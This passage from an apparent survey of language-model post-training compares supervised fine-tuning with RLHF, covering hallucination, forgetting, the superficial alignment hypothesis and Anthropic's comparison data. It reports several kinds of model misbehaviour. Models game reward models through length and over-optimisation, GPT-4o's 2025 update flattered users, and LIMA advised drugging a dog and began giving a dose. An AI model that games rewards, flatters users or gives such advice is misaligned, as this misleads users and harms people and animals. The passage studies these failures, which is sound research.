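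A perfect judge picking the best of 16 answers from the imitator will choose one that beats, on average, about 94% of the imitator's answers, even though nobody has written a demonstration of that quality. Kirk and colleagues tested this with a learned reward model as the judge, and the selected answers beat ordinary SFT answers on both summaries and general instructions. Picking the best of 16 cannot produce an answer the model never writes, but reinforcement learning can go further, because each round makes good answers more common and the next round selects from those.

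Demonstrations also do not show what to avoid. Training on an answer raises its probability, and because probabilities add up to 1, the total probability of all other answers must fall, whether they are bad or just as good. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every example has a reward of +1. A comparison includes a rejected answer, which should matter most for faults the model is prone to, such as inventing a plausible citation. Training on thousands of demonstrations with genuine citations never directly penalises a fake one. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which only penalising wrong answers often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

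### Practice on the model's own mistakes

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a labeller's well-written text. In use, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose that at each token it has a 1% chance of writing something no labeller would have written. After 100 tokens, the chance that it has done so at least once is 63%. Its text then differs from its training examples, which makes further mistakes more likely. *Why do we need RLHF?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this mismatch exposure bias and argues that RLHF can reduce it because RLHF is on-policy, meaning the model trains on outputs it has just produced.

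The argument is strongest for tasks such as driving, where a driver who drifts out of lane can learn to steer back. A language model cannot delete what it has written, so Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument applies unless the model can backtrack.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) let a model try again in a card game by including its earlier attempts and a checking program's replies in its prompt. They then tested the model under different rules. Training with up to ten attempts had raised its success rate on this test by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for training with a single attempt and the same amount of computation. This suggests that practicing on its own failures helps a model when it can respond to them.

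### Forward and reverse KL

Another difference between the two kinds of training is how they treat variety. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course on post-training, derives it from the two directions of the KL divergence. With π_data for the distribution of the labellers' answers and π* for the best model under the penalised reward, the two methods minimise:

SFT: KL(π_data ‖ π), the forward KL

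RLHF: KL(π ‖ π*), the reverse KL

The forward KL averages over the demonstrations, so it becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something labellers often write. The reverse KL, the form used in InstructGPT's penalty, averages over the model's own answers, so it increases little when the model stops giving some good answers.

Suppose that formal and casual answers to a prompt are equally good, while a muddled mixture of the two is bad. Two models each miss the target in a different way:

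| | Target | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal answer | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Muddled mixture | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Casual answer | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The spread-out model has the lower forward KL, although 40% of its answers are muddled, and the concentrated model has the lower reverse KL, although it has almost stopped giving casual answers. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly would score zero in both directions, so the direction matters less for large models than the example suggests. But the targets also differ, because SFT trains the model to match everything the labellers wrote, while π* itself gives most of its probability to high-scoring answers when the KL penalty is small.

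Kirk and colleagues measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarise. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT, though they contradicted one another about as often as before. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its SFT version, reduced both quality and variety.

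SFT does not always preserve variety. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by a member of the AI company Conjecture, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, was more prone than its RLHF-trained successor to give nearly the same answer every time. Repeating the same demonstrations can reduce variety. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), token entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, was 0.184 after moderate training and 0.024 in a model trained until it had almost memorised its examples. SFT keeps a model's answers varied only if the examples are varied and training stops before the model has nearly memorised them.

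### Why demonstrations come first

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives, and collecting comparisons between the model's answers has the same limit. If a base model gives a usable answer once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of batches of eight attempts will contain no usable answer, and the labeller will have to choose between failures.

Chu and colleagues tried skipping this step with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. Every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checking program could not extract a result, so there was nothing to reward. Some base models do improve without SFT, as the Chinese company DeepSeek found, possibly because they already give usable answers often enough.

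More SFT is not always better preparation. These are the results that *When RL Fails after SFT* gives for a set of mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning:

| Amount of SFT | Training loss | Solved on first attempt | Further problems solved with more attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 0.178 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Excessive | 0.002 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

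The heavily trained model does best on the first attempt, but it has fewer additional solutions for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen. A team that chose its starting model for reinforcement learning by first-attempt accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one. Chu and colleagues saw a similar failure in a heavily fine-tuned model, which kept applying the rule from its SFT examples no matter how much reinforcement learning followed.

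### Teaching a model to invent

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. A labeller who knows who founded an obscure company writes the founder's name in an answer. If the model learned this fact in pre-training, the demonstration teaches it to use facts it has learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to produce a plausible name. Demonstrations of "I don't know" instead teach the model to withhold facts it has learned. The labeller cannot avoid both errors without knowing which facts the model has learned.

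Reinforcement learning could avoid this by responding to the model's own answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, answering has a positive expected reward only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The model could then learn to answer only in those cases. This requires a judge who can recognise a wrong answer, which labellers in a hurry often can't do.

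Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim about demonstrations. They first asked a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family questions about places, people and companies. They asked each question ten times, each time with a different set of solved examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

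The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, which had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A formula fitted to the results gives accuracy on new questions, in per cent, as:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

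Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the facts are known and the model has learned only those, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

The damage extended to facts the model had reliably known. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the easiest questions correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data. The most useful training facts were those the base model got right only some of the time.

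These results support the advice not to drill a model on new facts in post-training. They do not fully confirm Schulman's explanation, because Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers, which a model may give because it has forgotten something or because it has learned to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study that provides more direct evidence. When fine-tuned models were asked questions they could not answer, their responses imitated the training answers to other questions they had been unable to answer.

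### New situations

Kirk and colleagues tested how well SFT and RLHF prepare a model for requests unlike its training examples. RLHF gave better answers than SFT in every test, but it clearly transferred better only to the most unfamiliar requests. For summarisation, they trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles, with GPT-4 judging the summaries against human-written ones. Both methods lost about as much in moving to news. For general instructions, they also lost about equally on a moderately different set of requests, but RLHF lost much less on requests that chained several steps together.

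Chu and colleagues found a much starker difference. In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Starting from the same fine-tuned model, the team continued with either SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation. The scores below are percentages under the changed conditions:

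| Change | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, scenes as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, scenes as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The reward came from a program that checked the answers, so these figures are not direct evidence about human preferences. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% also looks too large to be a loss of spatial ability. A model that had learned to write "northeast" regardless of the instructions would fail nearly every step, even if it had kept its spatial ability.

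*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It traces much of SFT's apparent memorisation to training prompts that never changed. SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning when the demonstrations included varied instructions and worked reasoning, though the study covered only two tasks and two models.

Work from 2026 also emphasizes the role of training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap in models that handle images and text by filtering the SFT examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalizes to new problems if the methods they need were common enough in its training data. Reinforcement learning spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers, which helps when a new problem needs a rarer method. This conflicts with the usual view that reinforcement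 learning reduces variety. Which effect occurs probably depends on the reward and the length of training.

### Old skills

Training a model on a new task can also damage its existing abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on the unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

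SFT trains the model to cover the new demonstrations, which may be very unlike anything it used to write. Reinforcement learning is supposed to drop alternatives, but it works with answers the model already gives, so among the many ways of solving the new task, it tends to find one close to the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct. SFT trained the network on labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct ones, while reinforcement learning let it settle on any correct label. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the new task. A single curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, compared with 71% for the language models.

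They then calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of answers to train on seems to matter more than the algorithm. In a further test, reinforcement learning's advantage came from training on the model's own outputs, and penalising wrong answers made no discernible difference.

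Reinforcement learning does not always protect old skills. InstructGPT's reading comprehension fell much more after reinforcement learning without pre-training text mixed in than after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only correct answers to narrow tasks, while a reward model that scores style and tone on every kind of request may move the model much further from its starting point.

### Is selected SFT already reinforcement learning?

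Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, challenge the contrast itself. Their argument applies to SFT on selected answers. Suppose that a model μ writes answers, a judge gives good ones a reward R of 1 and bad ones 0, and SFT uses only the good ones. Because u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive number u, the expected reward of the trained model π satisfies:

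Σ π(y) R(y) ≥ Σ μ(y) R(y) · [ 1 + ln( π(y) / μ(y) ) ]

SFT maximises the log-probability of the selected answers, which is the only part of the right-hand side that depends on π. SFT on selected answers therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If μ gives the one good answer 20% of the time and π gives it 80% of the time, the expected reward is 0.80, but the bound is only 0.48. The bound gets looser as π moves away from μ. Jiang and colleagues explain that Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving the examples different weights.

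*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar connection to explain a weakness of SFT. Written as reinforcement learning, SFT rewards only an exact match with the demonstration, and weights that reward by 1/π(y | x). A demonstration to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 2, while one at 0.001 has a weight of 1,000. The demonstrations with the lowest probability therefore have a disproportionate influence. To correct this, the paper proposes multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability.

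The mathematics is sound, but comparisons are still needed because someone has to select the answers. OpenAI's labellers selected them for text-davinci-002, so the model was trained with the SFT loss but relied heavily on human judgement. Selection still discards the bad answers, and the selected ones go out of date as the model changes. According to Lambert's *Q&A 3*, reinforcement learning therefore keeps two advantages, which are that it can learn from mistakes and that it uses fresh answers. Lambert regards SFT as the foundation and adds that training mostly with SFT can still produce great models.

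### When the score stops measuring quality

Comparisons have their own weakness, which Stiennon and colleagues had already found: under strong training, the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the answers less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimisation in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained the language model against the smaller models.

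The gold score rose and then fell, as the human ratings had. For reinforcement learning, it roughly followed:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The model at first finds really better answers, but later it increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance from the starting model.

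Another remedy is to average several reward models, so that a bad answer scores highly only if they all overrate it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reward models share some errors. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers. Where a program can check the answer, they have often dropped the KL penalty because, as Lambert notes, rewards from such checks are much less prone to over-optimisation.

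Length is the simplest feature for a reward model to overrate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the rise in reward on three sets of preference data. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. Developers have tried penalising length, balancing the preference data and correcting for length in evaluations. None of these fully solves the problem, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

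### Flattery

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed human comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one. Google researchers found in 2023 that instruction tuning, without any comparisons, also made models more likely to repeat a user's opinion. They reduced this tendency with extra training examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer.

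On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

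The usual tests did not catch the problem. The update scored well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and the company relied on the scores and trial results. It has since promised to add such a test and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the ratings are good.

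## 2023 to 2026: how few demonstrations are enough, and what that proves about pre-training

OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations to train InstructGPT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, and post-training only teaches it which of them its users want. If so, far fewer than 13,000 demonstrations should be enough.

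### A thousand demonstrations

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an academic instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered as many subjects as possible, while the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

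Although there were only a thousand demonstrations, their answers came to about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than InstructGPT's, because a wikiHow article is much longer than a typical labeller's answer.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The best-known result is that LIMA won or tied 43% of its comparisons with GPT-4. It won or tied 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. These models were not built on LLaMA, so the last result may owe as much to LLaMA as to the thousand demonstrations. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations from a dataset called Alpaca.

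In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on more varied prompts and better answers improved ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, but using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not.

The most persuasive result concerns conversation. LIMA's thousand demonstrations each had only one turn, and it failed in 15 of 42 replies when people talked to it at length. After 30 dialogues were added to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model from scratch how to keep track of a conversation, which suggests that LIMA had learned this in pre-training. A small set of demonstrations was less effective for safety. LIMA had 13 demonstrations of refusing a harmful request and responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. When asked what to slip a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and began to explain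 the dose.

### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make base models act as assistants without further training. Like Askell and colleagues, they used a prompt, but theirs, called URIAL, was only 1,011 tokens long. It contained general instructions and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. OpenAI's models scored answers to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, while Meta's own RLHF-trained version averaged 4.67. For the 7-billion-parameter model, URIAL averaged 4.33 and Meta's version 4.47. URIAL did poorly on mathematics and code, and Lin and colleagues accept that such tasks may still require further training.

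They also measured where a tuned model and its base model differ. The tuned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same question and partial answer and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and seldom names or facts. The two models differed most in the first few tokens.

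So once an answer has begun in the right way, a base model would mostly continue it as the tuned model does. But this measure of agreement gives every token the same weight, even though a single token can decide whether an answer is correct. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding $204, $160 and $330. The tuned Llama 2 correctly wrote $694, but the base model would have written 8 as the first digit. The token analysis in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier work on chat implied.

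Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10:

| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
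| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL's first-turn scores hardly change from one model to the next, while the tuned models improve a great deal. URIAL matched tuning on Llama 2, but not on stronger models. Its second-turn scores are low partly because the prompt contains only one-turn examples. With two-turn examples, the second-turn score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

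The three examples also helped less than they seemed to. A Mistral base model scored 7.00 with URIAL and 6.61 with no examples, as long as it always chose its most probable token and a penalty discouraged repetition. With more random sampling, the base model's answers got much worse, while the tuned model's stayed good. Post-training therefore seems to make good answers reliable, even where the base model's most probable answer was already decent.

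### Style without the knowledge

LIMA and URIAL were both evaluated by asking people or models which answers they preferred. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed that such judgments can mislead in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Many developers at the time were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. The researchers did the same with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on factual questions from Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the imitation models did worse than the base models they started from.

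| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitator's comparison of two learning algorithms was neatly organised but completely wrong, and workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

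These results weaken LIMA's evidence more than its hypothesis. LIMA's raters may also have rewarded style. But the results fit the hypothesis, because if knowledge comes from pre-training, imitating a better-informed model should add little of it. Gudibande and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, and found that a larger base model helped far more than additional imitation data. The gain from the 6,000 factual questions is harder to interpret, because it may reflect new facts or practice in giving short answers from memory.

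### More examples, more correct answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require combining facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

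P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The gain per example shrinks quickly, and the law must fail before accuracy reaches 100%. Within the tested range, though, performance did not level off after a small set of demonstrations.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's thousand demonstrations and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on a thousand worked examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the more accurate version's 0.24% of the time.

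GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. After 100 examples, the models made few formatting mistakes, but reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the full training set of 7,500 problems. The hypothesis therefore looks right about how quickly a model learns a format. The later gains could come from new ability or from more reliable use of existing ability, and accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish the two. Later studies of reinforcement learning investigated this question by giving base models many attempts at each problem.

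Raghavendra and colleagues regard the number of examples as important, but their content matters at least as much. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, after fine-tuning on only 817 carefully selected problems with detailed chains of reasoning. The paper attributes the result to the mathematical knowledge that recent models acquire in pre-training, which would also explain why older models needed more examples.

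Raghavendra and colleagues then tested whether post-training helps a model with facts it could not have met in pre-training. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data of their Llama 3 model ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most-streamed song. They compared the base model with a copy post-trained to answer such questions step by step, using only older facts. The scores are percentages:

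| Access to the news | Base, direct | Base, further step | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, further step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

They conclude that post-training makes a model better at both absorbing and using new knowledge. The evidence for absorbing it is weak, because the post-trained model was already ahead before it had any access to the news, and fine-tuning on the events improved the two models by similar amounts: 57 and 49 points on direct questions, 25 and 28 on harder ones. There is stronger evidence that post-training helps a model use new knowledge. With the event in the prompt, the post-trained model gained 44 points on the harder questions, twice as much as the base model.

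### What the output layer can account for

Whether working step by step counts as a format or an ability depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues chose one based on the structure of the network. At each position, the network processes the preceding text into a long list of numbers, h. The output layer, a matrix W, then converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers froze the base model and trained only a correction to this last matrix, ΔW. The new scores were:

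(W + ΔW) · h

They adjusted ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions to the corrected ones. Chen and colleagues call whatever the correction can reproduce "superficial knowledge", because the rest of the network still processes the text exactly as before. These are their results for Llama 2, as percentages:

| Test and model size | Base | Base with corrected output layer | Tuned |
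| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

On average, the correction recovered 58% of the gain on mathematics and 78% of the gain on truthfulness. It recovered the entire gain on the tests of toxic and unsafe output. In the addition problem, the corrected model set out its work neatly, as the tuned model did, but still got $894.

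The remaining gap shows that tuning changed more than the output layer, but not that it taught the model arithmetic, since a base model may hold information internally that never reaches its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for such information in six base models and their post-trained versions. In one test, the models had to judge whether statements were true, including some containing "not". Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal numbers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

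Post-training had the opposite effect when the models had to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Internal classifiers again separated the texts well, but post-training made the models' answers less accurate on average. Laubrock traced this change in two models whose developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each training stage. It arose during supervised fine-tuning and depended on the network's early layers. Post-training can therefore alter much more than the last layer, even when it only changes how a model uses information it already has.

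### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that does not depend on where in the network a change occurs. They define a task T as a range of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

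C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A second quantity gives the program free access to a model's parameters, θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A program that solved word problems from scratch would have to include English grammar, arithmetic and many facts about everyday things such as shops and trains, whereas one with access to a language model might need only a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

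No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs in Python and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the second quantity. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain demonstrations for fine-tuning the model, and others contain a small set of additional parameters. The team compressed the prompts and demonstrations with the model, so text that it predicts well takes up little space. They did not count software libraries or the work of finding the program towards the length.

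The programs were very short. On GSM8K, three open base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. The script for prompt-type programs takes 3,704 bits, so the prompt itself was probably about 650 bits long. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4. That model was pre-trained on about 23.7 terabytes of data.

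The team also compared models before and after post-training. When the smaller Olmo 3 had random parameters, no program raised its GSM8K score above 1.1%. After pre-training it reached 67.6%, but needed a program of 5 million bits, or about 625 kilobytes. The pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score of 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, hardly improved either model's score. On this account, pre-training makes good performance possible, and after post-training a model needs almost no further information to achieve it.

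The size of this effect is uncertain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data for both models included GSM8K training problems. Their pre-trained checkpoints also come from before mid-training, a late phase of next-token training on selected data, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens. Some of the change they attribute to post-training may have happened during mid-training. Also, 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the size of all SmolLM3's parameters. A program of that length could contain the post-trained model and score about 82.8%, so the 58.4% figure reflects the limits of the fine-tuning methods they tried.

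### Which disagreements remain

Part of the dispute was over what the hypothesis means. Raghavendra and colleagues took it to mean that a few examples bring a model close to its best possible performance, and showed that they do not. Once the definition includes δ, their result no longer conflicts with LIMA. A program of half a kilobyte brings the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, and one of about 150 kilobytes brings it to 78.4%. The longest programs did little better, so the last few percentage points may require far more information.

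In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because post-training does much more than adjust a model's style. But he also describes post-training as elicitation, which means drawing out what the base model can already do, so he agrees with Zhou and colleagues that most of the ability comes from pre-training.

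Measurements also showed that retraining only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, gives longer programs and lower accuracy than other ways of adapting the model. The gap they found on mathematics is therefore not evidence that a large amount of information was missing. Other researchers had argued that fine-tuning adds little because its changes compress to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would be 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the 30 million bits in the study's largest training set, so this method overstates how much information fine-tuning adds from the data.

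A short program does not prove that the model already had the ability. The rules of a new card game fit in a kilobyte, and a model that plays well after reading them has learned something new, even though it relied on pre-training to understand them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and standard measures of description length do not cleanly distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching one. The paper proposes a new measure for this purpose and develops it on toy models.

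A short program can also be hard to find, and each of these programs works for only one test. An assistant has to handle whatever its users ask without a separate program for each task. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data to train such an assistant.

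## 2022 to 2025: the recipes that were published in detail

A general assistant needs far more post-training data than LIMA's thousand demonstrations. Between 2022 and 2025, three developers described in detail how they obtained theirs. Anthropic began with comparisons alone and then had a model produce much of the data. Meta paid people for more than a million comparisons and later used its models to write most of the demonstrations. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, started with data written largely by models. Newer models have long surpassed the scores in these papers, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing one training stage with the next.

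### Anthropic's comparisons

For InstructGPT, labellers wrote example answers before anyone compared the model's answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant without the writing step. Training began with a context-distilled model, which behaved as if a prompt of sample conversations came before every request. This model already gave usable answers, so people could start comparing them at once.

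Crowdworkers, most of them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, chatted with the model and chose between two answers at every turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic selected the workers for their writing and did not test how well they judged answers. Its researchers later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project.

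The comparisons came in three batches, with answers from successively better models:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

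Writing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score is called rejection sampling. Anthropic used both this and the weekly updates to collect comparisons between good answers. A reward model needs these comparisons to score a well-trained model reliably, but the first batch contained few of them. To test this, Anthropic trained two assistants on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one using only the first batch and the other an even mixture of all three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the second assistant, so the same number of comparisons was more useful when the answers were closer to what the trained model would write.

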